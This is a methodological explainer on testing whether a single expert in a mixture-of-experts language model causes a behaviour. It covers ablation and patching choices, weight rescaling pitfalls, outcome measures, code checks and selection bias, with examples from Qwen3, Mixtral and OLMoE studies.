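# Testing whether a single expert causes a behaviour in a mixture-of-experts model: controls and statistical safeguards

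## What a single-expert claim says and what else could explain the result

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network, today usually a large language model, in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token (a word or part of a word, the unit in which the model reads and writes text). This saves computation because most of the model is idle at any moment. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model used throughout this literature, each of the 48 layers has 128 experts and runs eight of them per token.

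The name "expert" suggests a division of labour, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have looked for one. In a typical experiment, they remove one expert, or restore one in a run they have deliberately damaged, and see a behaviour change. They then attribute that behaviour, such as handling dates or recalling where places are, to the expert. The attribution is sometimes right, but the same observation also fits several less interesting explanations, and testing a single-expert claim mostly means ruling those out.

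### The layer equation

For each token the model keeps a long vector of numbers, the hidden state h, and each layer adds an update to it. In a mixture-of-experts layer a small network, the router, scores every expert on the basis of h and keeps the k highest scorers; this is top-k selection. The router then converts the scores into positive routing weights. Each selected expert computes an output vector from h, and the layer multiplies every output by its routing weight and adds the results:

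y = Σ g_e(h) · E_e(h)

Here E_e(h) is the output of expert e, g_e(h) is its routing weight (some papers say gate weight), and y is the layer's update. Experts outside the top k have weight zero, so they drop out of the sum. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the layer this way and note that models differ in how they compute the weights. Some models normalise over only the selected experts, so that the weights add up to 1, and others normalise over all experts.

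An expert's contribution is the vector it adds to the sum, g_e(h) · E_e(h), and its contribution norm is the length of that vector. An expert with a smaller weight can have a larger contribution norm. For example, an expert with weight 0.1 and an output of length 30 adds a vector of length 3, while an expert with weight 0.4 and an output of length 5 adds one of length 2. Herbst and colleagues measure an expert's activity by its contribution norm because a selected expert's output may still be close to zero. An expert's co-active experts are the others that the router selected in the same layer for the same token.

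Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) studies OLMoE, which has no shared experts, Qwen1.5-MoE, which has one alongside 60 routed experts, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has two alongside 64. A shared expert's output is part of the layer's update, so an experiment that restores the whole layer also restores the shared experts, and their part of the effect cannot be attributed to any routed expert.

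### Ablation, patching and the measure of effect

Ablation means removing an expert's contribution and measuring what changes. Engmann and colleagues replace the expert's output with zero at one token and record the change in the loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token.

Patching works in the opposite direction. The experimenter runs the model once on a clean prompt and once on a corrupted version, then puts a component's value from the clean run into the corrupted run. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the subject of the sentence. To patch a whole layer, they replace its corrupted output with its clean output. To patch one expert, they add the difference between its clean and corrupted contributions. This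 difference is the patch vector, and its length replaces the contribution norm in patching experiments.

The logit difference is a common outcome measure for both methods. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", Lu and colleagues subtract the logit of a wrong answer, Milan, from the logit of the right answer, Virginia. Each one-point increase in this difference multiplies the ratio of Virginia's probability to Milan's by about 2.7.

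Rescue is the logit difference after patching minus the logit difference in the corrupted run. If the logit difference is 3.0 in the intact run, 0.5 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the rescue is 1.0 of the 2.5 logits that the corruption removed.

### An invented example

The following numbers come from no real model. An experimenter chose expert A as a candidate on one set of prompts, and then patched each active expert of the same layer in turn on 100 validation prompts, which played no part in the choice. The router selects the same four experts every time. Patching the whole layer rescues 1.00 logits, and the averages for the separate experts are these:

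| Expert | Routing weight | Patch norm | Rescue (logits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (candidate) | 0.40 | 6 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.35 | 3 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.10 | 1 | 0.06 |

The four rescues add up to 0.96 rather than 1.00. Their sum need not match the whole-layer figure, because the later layers do not respond in strict proportion to the update.

Patching expert A restores three times as much of the behaviour as patching expert B. But A also has the highest routing weight and by far the longest patch vector, which could explain the larger effect.

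### Five claims of rising strength

"Expert A does this" can mean at least five things, and each calls for its own comparison.

1. **The layer matters.** The comparison is between the corrupted run with the whole layer patched and the same run without the patch. The 1.00 logits in the example support this claim, and nothing about A follows from it. Mixtral-8x7B, a model that runs two of eight experts per token, supplies a real case: Lu and colleagues rescued 0.457 logits by restoring its layer 19, yet the expert they had picked there rescued less, on average, than the co-active experts they compared it with.
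2. **The expert has an effect.** Here the experimenter compares the same prompts with and without the intervention on A, and asks whether the average change differs from zero. A's 0.60 is the relevant number.
3. **The expert has more effect than comparable experts.** This needs the same intervention on B, C and D, on the same prompts. Specificity is the candidate's effect minus theirs. The word "comparable" carries a good deal of weight, since an expert with a quarter of A's routing weight may not be a fair opponent.
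4. **The effect is selective for the behaviour.** Now the expert stays the same and the behaviour varies: the experimenter intervenes on A and measures other tasks.
5. **The expert alone carries the behaviour.** Patching A should restore everything the layer restores, removing A should abolish the behaviour, and no set of components without A should be able to bring it back. In the example A already falls short at 0.60 out of 1.00. So does the best-supported single expert in the study by Lu and colleagues, L44E069 in Qwen3, which accounts for about half of its layer's rescue.

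Many candidates that affect a behaviour do not affect it selectively. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) linked six groups of 16 experts in Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model, to one language or skill each, then removed each group. In five of the six cases, this hurt the group's own language or skill more than removing 16 random experts did. Only the Arabic group also passed their conservative test of selectivity, which required the worst side effect to be less than a third of the main effect. The count does not carry over to single experts because the study removed groups, but it does show that a real effect on the target behaviour is weak evidence that a component is dedicated to that behaviour.

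The claims in the list do not always imply one another. An expert could be perfectly selective for dates and still have a smaller effect on dates than its neighbour. But a reader who sees "expert A recalls locations" will usually take it to mean that the expert has an effect, an advantage over other experts and some selectivity, and quite possibly exclusivity.

### Rival explanations

**High routing weight.** The layer multiplied A's output by 0.40 and D's by 0.10. Perhaps any expert's output would have rescued as much at a weight of 0.40. The control is a co-active expert with nearly the same weight, here B.

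Some experiments choose the candidate expert by its routing weight, which could itself explain the result. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained a small model with 1,024 very simple experts per layer and knocked out the top-weighted expert at each layer in turn. On the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", one knockout cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6 to 3.9 percent. We cannot tell from the knockout alone how much of that drop is due to what the expert computes and how much to the weight the router gave it.

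In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tried to separate the effect of an expert's identity from the effect of its weight in Qwen3. They forced experts into the selected set at chosen weights, using either the experts that religious words most often activate or random ones. With the religion experts, the probability of religious words stayed at its normal level at a weight of 0.125 but rose to 3.45 times that level at 0.42, roughly the weight a naturally top-ranked expert receives. Random experts never raised it above normal. Both the identity of the experts and their weight therefore mattered. This is limited evidence for a single-expert claim, because they steered one expert in each of 16 layers at once, and the gain at 0.42 was not statistically significant on a second list of religious words.

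**Large contribution.** A's patch vector is twice as long as B's and six times as long as D's. A longer vector moves the hidden state further, whatever it encodes. The experimenter can control for this by comparing experts with similar contribution norms, or by scaling the patch vectors to a common length before patching. Real models contain extreme cases. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) traces enormous values in the hidden states of Qwen3-30B-A3B to three experts in its early layers (68 in layer 1, 92 in layer 2 and 82 in layer 3). In language models, such values can be up to 100,000 times larger than the rest. Removing such an expert would probably disturb almost any behaviour.

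**Any active expert would do.** The behaviour may need a certain amount of intact input from the layer, largely regardless of which expert supplies it. Testing this requires blocking other experts that are active on the same token, because an expert that the router did not select has weight zero and contributes nothing. Ternovtsii and Bilak report that blocking one expert they had labelled "temporal" lowered the probability of time words by 33.7 percent, while blocking a random expert changed it by 0.0 percent. The router in their model makes about a dozen selections per token from 1,024 experts, so a random expert has roughly a one percent chance of being active on a given token, and blocking an inactive expert changes nothing. The experiment shows that the temporal expert has an effect, but not whether another active expert would have had as large an effect.

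**General damage.** Ablation can harm the model as a whole, so that the behaviour under study declines along with everything else. Researchers can check for this by testing other behaviours and measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looked for the experts behind particular factual answers and found that deactivating the same number of experts at random already had a non-negligible impact. Deactivating the chosen experts did significantly more harm, so the method did better than chance, but comparing them only with the intact model would have overstated its success. Patching is less prone to this problem because it moves the run back towards its intact state, though a patch may improve every behaviour a little.

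**Luck in a large search.** Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 × 128 = 6,144 experts. The largest of 6,144 noisy measurements will look impressive even if no expert matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience study that scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found "brain regions" predictive of social emotions. Several interpretability methods, including causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations for neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The controls are retesting on fresh prompts and correcting statistically for the number of experts searched. Shortlisting experts by routing statistics is not a safe substitute, because Engmann and colleagues found no routing statistic that reliably predicted the effect of ablation.

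Testing expert A on fresh prompts removes the bias of choosing and testing it on the same data. The fresh prompts don't show why A has an advantage over B, which could come from A's identity, its longer patch vector, or, in small part, its slightly higher weight. Whether A's effect is specific to this behaviour is also unknown, because nobody has yet measured another.

### Claim language and hidden assumptions

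Interpretability papers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports. In *Position*, which argues that the field needs the vocabulary of causal inference, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They used Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are associations (A and B occur together), interventions (changing A changes B) and counterfactuals (for this very input, B would have been different had A been different). They rated each claim twice, once for the rung its method can reach and once for the rung its wording implies. For 53.5 percent of the claims, the wording implied a higher rung than the method could reach. Typically the researchers had used patching, which is an intervention, but described the result with terms such as "encodes" or "the circuit", which Joshi and colleagues place on the top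 rung. The wording "Expert A stores the locations of roads" would also belong there.

The figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 percent, and it drops to 47 percent if one excuses the claims whose only fault is a definite article or a conventional verb. Language models did most of the annotation. Seven of them rated every claim and agreed only moderately on the size of the gap (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the fact-checking against original papers covered 12 of the 50. A hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rating. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured what a reader could take away from the wording, which in roughly half the sampled claims encourages too strong a reading.

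A successful patch shows that restoring a component, such as an expert, is enough to shift the output on average. It does not show that the behaviour needs that component or that no other component could produce the same shift, so it cannot establish that one expert alone is responsible for the behaviour.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a separate paper from May of that year, want a reporting rule. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before a measured change counts as evidence for a particular cause. Any paper that makes a causal claim should, on their proposal:

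- state in the abstract that the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that leads from the measurement to the cause;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
- test each core assumption, or at least state what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

They name three assumptions behind patching: the patched components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour. A single-expert claim requires at least one more assumption, that the comparison experts are a fair comparison.

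Lin and Liu offer thin evidence that the problem is widespread. They report that none of 30 papers has a dedicated section on identification assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell whether the main texts had one. Their audit of main texts also found no such section, but it covered only ten papers, chosen by hand and coded by one person. Lin and Liu point out that their argument does not depend on the count.

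Joshi and colleagues answer three objections to their rule: that interpretability is engineering, that formal disclosure is premature, and that the sections would turn into boilerplate. A better objection starts from econometrics, where they got the rule. Economists need identification assumptions largely because they often cannot intervene and must infer causes from observed behaviour. A researcher studying a model can remove expert A on any number of prompts while holding the rest of the input constant. The resulting drop in logit difference on those prompts is a measurement that needs hardly any assumption. Where assumptions are needed, a control is more useful than a declaration, so comparing A with B is better than declaring that routing weight does not explain A's effect. Joshi and colleagues also attribute to Nanda and others the pragmatic position that interpretability should be judged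 by success on well-chosen tasks. By that standard, if removing A suppresses an unwanted behaviour on fresh prompts and harms nothing else, that may be all an engineer needs.

This reply works for the claims that a layer matters and that an expert has an effect, but less well for stronger claims. Deciding which experts are comparable takes judgement, and more prompts of the same kind will not show whether some dormant component could replace A. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point against the pragmatic position. They argue that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same task but fail elsewhere.

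Disclosure can also be brief. Lu and colleagues have no numbered list of assumptions, but they write that their expert effects hold under fixed routing at the final position of the prompt and do not identify where the model stores knowledge. A sentence or two like that, next to the controls, meets most of Lin and Liu's request. The claim "Patching A rescued 0.60 logits on 100 fresh prompts, against 1.00 for the whole layer" requires almost nothing beyond the measurement, whereas "A is the expert responsible for the behaviour" requires every control described above and the assumption that nothing else in the model could take over.

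## Choosing the intervention and the measure of effect

Expert A in the invented example has a routing weight of 0.40. An experimenter who removes A must choose whether to discard that weight, pass part of it to a replacement expert, or divide it among B, C and D. Researchers call all of these edits ablation or deactivation, but the edits can give different results for the same expert on the same prompt.

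### Ways to remove an expert

**Zeroing the contribution with routing fixed** means letting the router choose as usual, then subtracting A's contribution from the layer's output. B, C and D keep their weights of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, and no other expert replaces A. Lu and colleagues and Engmann and colleagues both use this method. Because the layer's output changes by exactly the vector that A added, the result measures how much the model's prediction depended on A's contribution at this layer. Later layers still run normally. Their routers may pick different experts because the hidden state has changed, and that counts as part of A's effect.

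To mask expert A's router score, the experimenter sets it to minus infinity, or to a very large negative number, before the top-k selection. The next-ranked expert takes A's place, and the router recomputes the weights. Suppose the new expert would have a weight of 0.08 on the scale of the original four. B, C, D and the new expert then have weights of 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.08, which add up to 0.68. Dividing each by 0.68 gives 0.51, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.12.

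Masking shows how well the model performs without A, which is what an engineer who plans to delete A from a deployed model needs to know. It is harder to use masking to attribute a behaviour to A, because the measured change combines the loss of A, the addition of a replacement expert and a 47 percent increase in the weights of B, C and D. If the replacement can perform A's function, the effect may be close to zero even though A normally performs it.

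**Lowering the score to the minimum.** *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* replaces the expert's score with the lowest score in the layer for that token. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) goes slightly below the lowest score, then lets the model recompute its selection and weights as usual. The first paper argues that an extreme value such as minus one million would flatten the differences between the surviving weights.

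That does not follow for an ordinary softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The ratio of B's weight to C's is e^(z_B − z_C), where z_B and z_C are their scores, so A's score cannot affect it. In a model that normalises over the selected experts, masking A and lowering its score to the minimum are equivalent tests if both push A out of the top k, because they then produce identical weights.

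*Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) also tests smaller reductions of 2 and 5 points in an expert's score, which make selection less likely without ruling it out. A high-scoring expert may still be selected, but with a reduced weight. Raising an expert's score to the maximum forces it to be selected, which is a stronger intervention than removal. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that forcing an expert in fills one of the few active places, whereas removing one takes away one option among many.

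### Rescaling without a replacement

Some implementations drop the expert without replacing it and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1 again. If the dropped expert had weight w, the remaining weights sum to 1 − w, so rescaling multiplies each by 1/(1 − w).

| Expert removed | Routing weight | Multiplier for the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| B | 0.35 | 1.54 |
| C | 0.15 | 1.18 |
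| D | 0.10 | 1.11 |

Removing A enlarges every surviving contribution by 67 percent, while removing D enlarges them by only 11 percent. A's weight is four times D's, but the disturbance to each survivor is six times as large. The intervention is therefore biased towards high-weight experts, because removing A would disturb the rest of the layer far more than removing D even if neither contributed to the behaviour. Masking with a replacement has a milder form of the same bias. If the replacement has a weight of 0.08, masking A multiplies the surviving contributions by 1.47, and masking D multiplies them by 1.02.

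The disturbance can also make an expert's measured effect smaller than its contribution, or reverse its sign. Suppose A, B, C and D contribute 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06 to the logit difference, and that these effects add. Zeroing A under fixed routing lowers the logit difference by 0.60. With rescaling, the other three gain two thirds of their combined 0.36, so the measured drop is only 0.36. Removing D with rescaling takes away 0.06 but adds one ninth of the others' combined 0.90, so the logit difference rises by 0.04 and the behaviour appears to improve.

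Fixed routing also has a drawback. Zeroing A leaves the remaining experts with a total weight of 0.60, whereas the weights in the layer always summed to 1 during training. This puts the model in an unfamiliar state, more so than zeroing D does. This is one reason to compare A with an expert of similar weight, whichever intervention one uses.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, measured how much the choice of removal method matters. In five models, they disabled the less active half of the experts in every layer, using several methods on the same experts. Their outcome was perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss (lower is better).

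| Model | Selected weights sum to 1 | Intact | Routing fixed | Survivors rescaled | Rerouted, model's own weight rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | no | 10.9 | 799 | 16,073 | 233 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | no | 9.0 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 45.2 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | yes | 7.9 | 113 | 74 | 44 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | yes | 9.2 | 256 | 187 | 73 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 |

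The same experts are missing in each row, yet perplexity in DeepSeek-V2-Lite varies by a factor of about 15,000 depending only on how the surviving weights are treated. No method was best in every model. Of these three, fixed routing raised perplexity least in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but most in both Granite models, probably because so much of the usual weight was missing. Ablating one expert at one token will have a far smaller effect, so the table is better evidence of which methods are risky than of how large the error would be in a single-expert test.

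Rescaling severely disrupts OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite because their selected weights don't sum to 1 even before an expert is removed. If the selected weights sum to m and the removed expert had weight w, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 multiplies each by 1/(m − w). In OLMoE, m is typically about 0.4, so removing an expert with weight 0.10 multiplies the others by about 3.3. Rescaling would multiply them by 2.5 even if no expert were removed, so most of the measured "effect of the expert" in these models would come from the scaling.

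Rescaling the surviving experts' weights may do harm even where the weights normally sum to 1. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B so that dummy experts with no output could take some of the eight places. Rescaling the real experts' weights consistently lowered accuracy, likely because it inflated the layer's output.

### A steering result that depended on the total weight

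The total weight can also decide the result when an experimenter promotes experts. Athmaram and colleagues took a colon that introduces a type annotation in Python code and pushed it towards the experts that usually process the colon in clock times. To do this, they added a fixed bias to one expert's router score in each of many layers. Qwen3 then wrote strings of digits. The share of digits in its output rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 when they promoted random experts.

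The same bias had no such effect in OLMoE, where the digit share stayed at about 0.04. OLMoE takes its weights from a softmax over all 64 experts in a layer, and the weights of the eight selected experts normally sum to about 0.4. The large bias moved probability from unselected experts to the promoted one, raising the sum to about 0.98, so every steered layer added its expert output at more than twice the usual total weight. In Qwen3, which rescales the selected weights to sum to 1, the bias could only move weight between selected experts.

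Athmaram and colleagues then scaled the steered weights back to OLMoE's native total. The digit share now rose from 0.043 to 0.281, while random experts gave 0.00. Anyone who had stopped at the first result would have concluded that these experts don't influence format in OLMoE. The corrected effect is still modest, since only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time, and the steered text was very unlikely under the unmodified model (5.9 nats of loss per token, against 0.8 for the model's own text). A nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms.

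When testing a single expert, the experimenter should record the total routing weight before and after the intervention. If the total changes, some of the effect may come from the scale of the layer's output. Under fixed routing, removing an expert lowers the total by that expert's weight. The experimenter knows this weight exactly and can match it in the comparison expert.

### Building a patch vector

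For patching, Lu and colleagues first define an expert's contribution as an ablation difference. Let y(x) be the layer's output in run x, and let y without e be the output when the experimenter suppresses expert e under the routing of that run. The contribution is

c_e(x) = y(x) − y without e(x)

With no rerouting and no rescaling, this equals the contribution in the layer equation. The patch vector is then

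δ_e = c_e(clean) − c_e(corrupted)

The experimenter adds δ_e to the layer's output in the corrupted run and lets the later layers continue from there.

The corrupted prompt can change which experts the router selects as well as what they output, so an expert may be active in only one of the two runs. To illustrate how the formula handles this, suppose that contributions are single numbers and that expert A contributes 4 when active in the clean run and 1 when active in the corrupted run.

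| A is active in | Patch | Effect of adding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both runs | 4 − 1 = 3 | replaces A's corrupted contribution with its clean one |
| the clean run only | 4 − 0 = 4 | adds A's full clean contribution |
| the corrupted run only | 0 − 1 = −1 | takes out A's corrupted contribution |
| neither run | 0 | changes nothing |

If A is active only in the clean run, the corrupted run already has its full set of experts, and the patch adds A on top of them, a combination the router would never produce. If A is active only in the corrupted run, a positive rescue means that removing A helped, which is little evidence that A performs the behaviour. The number of prompts in each row is worth reporting, and any average over all prompts should be labelled as including the last row.

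An expert's average effect can change noticeably depending on whether the average includes prompts on which the expert was inactive. L44E069, the expert that Lu and colleagues singled out in Qwen3, was active in the clean run on 116 of 128 validation prompts. Its mean rescue is 0.463 over all 128 and 0.513 over the 116. The larger number measures the expert's effect when the router uses it, while the smaller one measures its role in the behaviour as a whole. Lu and colleagues use the smaller as their main result, which is safer because dropping inactive prompts makes any rarely used expert seem more important to the behaviour.

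In the same data, the rescue was exactly zero on 26 prompts, but the expert was inactive in the clean run on only 12. On at least 14 prompts, therefore, the expert was active in the clean run but there was no measurable rescue. Lu and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy. One possible explanation is rounding, since models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which can lose small changes in a logit.

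### Comparing outcome measures

Suppose an ablation lowers the logit of the correct token by 2 and leaves all other logits alone. The logit difference falls by 2 whatever the starting point. Probability and next-token loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability, respond very differently depending on how confident the model was:

| Probability before | Probability after | Fall in percentage points | Rise in loss (nats) |
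| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.98% | 99.85% | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 11.9% | 38.1 | 1.43 |
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.86 | 1.99 |

Athmaram and colleagues ran into a ceiling effect when they removed one naturally selected expert at one layer and compared the result with removing a matched expert outside the target path. On clock-time prompts, the probability of a suitable token was already 99.98 percent, so a null result there is not very informative. Religion prompts left more room for change, but the difference was still only −0.09 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.43 to 0.24). They call the experiment inconclusive and suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert.

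Using prompts on which the measure has room to change avoids the problem. Lu and colleagues kept only facts for which the right answer led the foil, the designated wrong answer, by at least 1 logit in the clean run and the corruption reduced that lead by at least 0.5. Such a filter makes effects easier to see but limits the claim to prompts that pass it.

**The logit difference** is the most sensitive of these measures and has no ceiling, but a patch can increase it either by raising the correct answer's logit or by lowering the foil's. An expert that only suppressed the foil "Milan" would appear to recall that the road is in Virginia. Lu and colleagues therefore split L44E069's rescue of 0.463 into a rise of 0.394 in the correct answer's logit and a fall of 0.069 in the foil's, so about 85 percent of the rescue came from the correct answer.

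The split should also be checked against probability and rank. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a rise of 0.394 in the true token's logit would mean nothing if every other token had risen equally. The patch raised the true token's probability on 67.2 percent of the prompts and improved its rank in the whole vocabulary on 65.6 percent. Restoring the expert alone therefore moved the model towards the right answer on most prompts, but never made that answer the model's top choice.

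**Next-token loss** requires no foil and works on ordinary text. It is a rather blunt measure of a single behaviour, since it rises whenever the correct token becomes less likely, for any reason. Its average can also hide a very uneven effect. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts at OLMoE's last layer, the mean loss increase was 0.431 nats, but the median was below 0.02. On the worst 5 percent of tokens, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats. An experimenter should look at the distribution before describing the average as the typical effect.

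**Probability** is easier to interpret than a logit, but a ratio of small probabilities can make an effect seem larger than it is. When Athmaram and colleagues steered Qwen3 towards experts associated with religion, religious words were about seven times as likely as with random experts. The absolute probabilities were 0.8 percent and 0.1 percent, and the generated text hardly changed.

**Generated text** is the measure closest to what people mean by a behaviour. It can miss a real change in the model's preferences, as with religion, or amplify a small one. In the clock-time experiment, steering only the first generated token raised the digit share from 0.085 to 0.21, and steering the first four raised it to 0.60. Once the model has written a few digits, further digits become more likely, so a large effect on a long output may have started as a small one.

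Text scores are noisy in both directions. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* counts how often deactivating experts turns a right answer wrong and how often it turns a wrong answer right. Deactivating random experts in GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, turned 5.0 percent of the right answers wrong and 3.9 percent of the wrong answers right. Reporting only the first figure would have made a nearly neutral intervention look harmful.

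An intervention can show an effect on one measure and none on another. When Salomone and colleagues removed a group of 16 experts linked to code, the share of programming problems the model solved did not change, but its loss on problem text rose by 1.29 nats. With only 60 problems and one run, the accuracy test could easily have missed a small effect. The experts clearly matter for processing code, but it is still unknown whether the model needs them to write working programs.

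The difference between the true and foil logits is a sensible primary measure for most single-expert tests. The experimenter should also report the two logits separately, along with probability and rank. A claim about what the model writes also needs a measurement on generated text. The experimenter should name the primary measure before looking at the validation results, because one of the four measures will often look favourable by chance.

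### Checking the code

Most of these experiments rely on hooks, pieces of code that attach to a layer and alter its output while the model runs. A faulty hook can produce a convincing result. Before collecting data, Engmann and colleagues ran four checks on each model:

1. **The loss matches a reference.** The average loss from their code had to agree with the loss from the standard Hugging Face software, within 0.01 at 16-bit precision or 0.0001 at 32-bit. A mismatch would suggest that the code scores the wrong token, for instance because it is off by one position, or counts padding.
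2. **Nothing remains after the hook comes off.** They measured the loss at one position before the ablation, during it and after clearing it. The first and last values had to agree within 0.001. Otherwise an earlier ablation is still active, and in a search over many experts every later measurement would inherit it.
3. **Different positions give different losses.** Among 100 positions in one text, more than half the losses had to be distinct. Too many repeated values would point to code that reads the same position again and again or returns an average for the whole text.
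4. **The ablation acts where the expert is active.** Removing the expert had to change the loss more at a position where the router had selected it than at one where it had not. If this fails, the hook may be editing the wrong expert, layer or token.

The fourth check can be stricter under fixed routing, because removing an inactive expert at a single position should change nothing there beyond rounding error. Engmann and colleagues repeated all four checks at every tested layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but at only one middle layer in each of the other two models.

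Masking needs its own check, a count confirming that the router never selects the masked expert. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis* requires this check before drawing any conclusion about quality, and Salomone and colleagues confirmed that their masked experts went from thousands of selections to none. Cheng and colleagues also ran their code with an empty list of disabled experts, which should reproduce the intact model exactly. In OLMoE, this test would expose unwanted rescaling, because the weights would jump from 0.4 to 1 even though no expert had been disabled.

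An empty list does not reveal this error in Qwen3, because the weights already sum to 1. Code that silently rescales the remaining weights after a removal could also pass all four of Engmann and colleagues' checks: the loss matches without the hook, the hook comes off cleanly, positions differ, and the effect is larger where the expert is active. Printing the remaining weights for a few tokens would reveal the error. When A is removed under fixed routing, B should still have a weight of 0.35, and a value of 0.58 means that the code has rescaled the weights.

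## Choosing a candidate and comparing it with co-active experts on fresh prompts

A sensible way to find a candidate is to measure the effect of every expert in a layer, or in the whole model, and take the expert with the largest effect. However, that measurement is a poor estimate of how much the candidate does, because the largest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate.

### The bias in a search

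An expert's measured effect is its true average effect plus an error that depends on which prompts the experimenter used. The search picks the expert with the largest measured effect. A large true effect or a positive error can put an expert at the top, so the selected expert's error tends to be positive.

To see how large the bias can get, suppose that no expert has any effect and that the errors are independent and normally distributed, all with the same standard error (the typical size of the error in an average). The best expert in the search would then show the following effect on average:

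| Independent candidates | Expected best, in standard errors | The same in logits, if the standard error is 0.06 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| 6,144 | 3.7 | 0.22 |

Lu and colleagues had a standard error of about 0.06 when they measured L44E069 in Qwen3 on 128 prompts. At that precision, if 6,144 experts all did nothing, the highest-scoring one would still appear to rescue 0.22 logits, slightly more than expert B in the invented example.

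Real searches depart from these assumptions in ways that can make luck matter less or more. Experts measured on the same prompts share some of their error, which usually lowers the expected best. An expert that the router never selects has an effect of exactly zero, so it cannot rank first by luck. But rescue is often near zero on most prompts and large on a few, so in a small sample a single prompt can make an expert rank first.

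If some experts do have effects, the bias depends on how close the largest true effects are. If two experts each have a true effect of 0.50, measured with a standard error of 0.10, the higher of the two results will average 0.56. If the true effects are 0.50 and 0.10, the expert with the larger effect will almost always have the higher result, and the bias is negligible. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard errors and therefore the bias.

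Fresh prompts remove the bias because their errors did not influence the choice of candidate. The validation average is then no more likely to overestimate the candidate's effect than to underestimate it. The experimenter must fix everything that the discovery results influenced, including the expert, layer, token position and outcome measure, before running the fresh prompts. Splitting 256 prompts into two halves makes each estimate less precise, with a standard error about 40 percent higher than if all 256 were used.

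### How Lu and colleagues chose their candidates

The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts that Meng and others published in 2022. Each of its 21,919 records has a subject, a prompt template, a true answer and a false answer, which serves as the foil. Lu and colleagues shuffled the records and worked down the list until they had 256 usable cases for each model, which took 390 records for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral. A case was usable if its true answer and foil were each one token long and it passed their two filters on the logit difference. They used half of each model's cases for discovery and half for validation.

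The noise added to the subject was a single Gaussian draw per prompt, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's whole table of token vectors. In Qwen3, this noise lowered the logit difference by an average of 5.7 in the validation cases, so it destroyed most of the model's knowledge about the subject.

The search had two stages, both on the discovery cases alone:

1. **Layer sweep.** They patched each layer in turn at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, and kept the layer with the highest average rescue. This was layer 44 in Qwen3 and layer 19 in Mixtral.
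2. **Expert choice.** Within that layer, they considered only experts that were active in the clean run in at least 64 of the 128 discovery cases. From these they took the one with the highest average rescue. The winners were expert 69 in Qwen3 (L44E069), active in 112 cases, and expert 6 in Mixtral (L19E006), active in 91.

They then fixed the layer and the expert before turning to the validation cases.

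The layer sweep compares 48 layers in Qwen3 and 32 in Mixtral, and the layer that scores highest may not do so again on new cases. In Mixtral, the sweep chose layer 19, but layer 21 rescued more on the validation cases (0.496 against 0.457), so layer 19 is one of several layers that would have done about equally well. In Qwen3, layer 44 kept a clear lead, with 0.901 against 0.592 for the next best layer.

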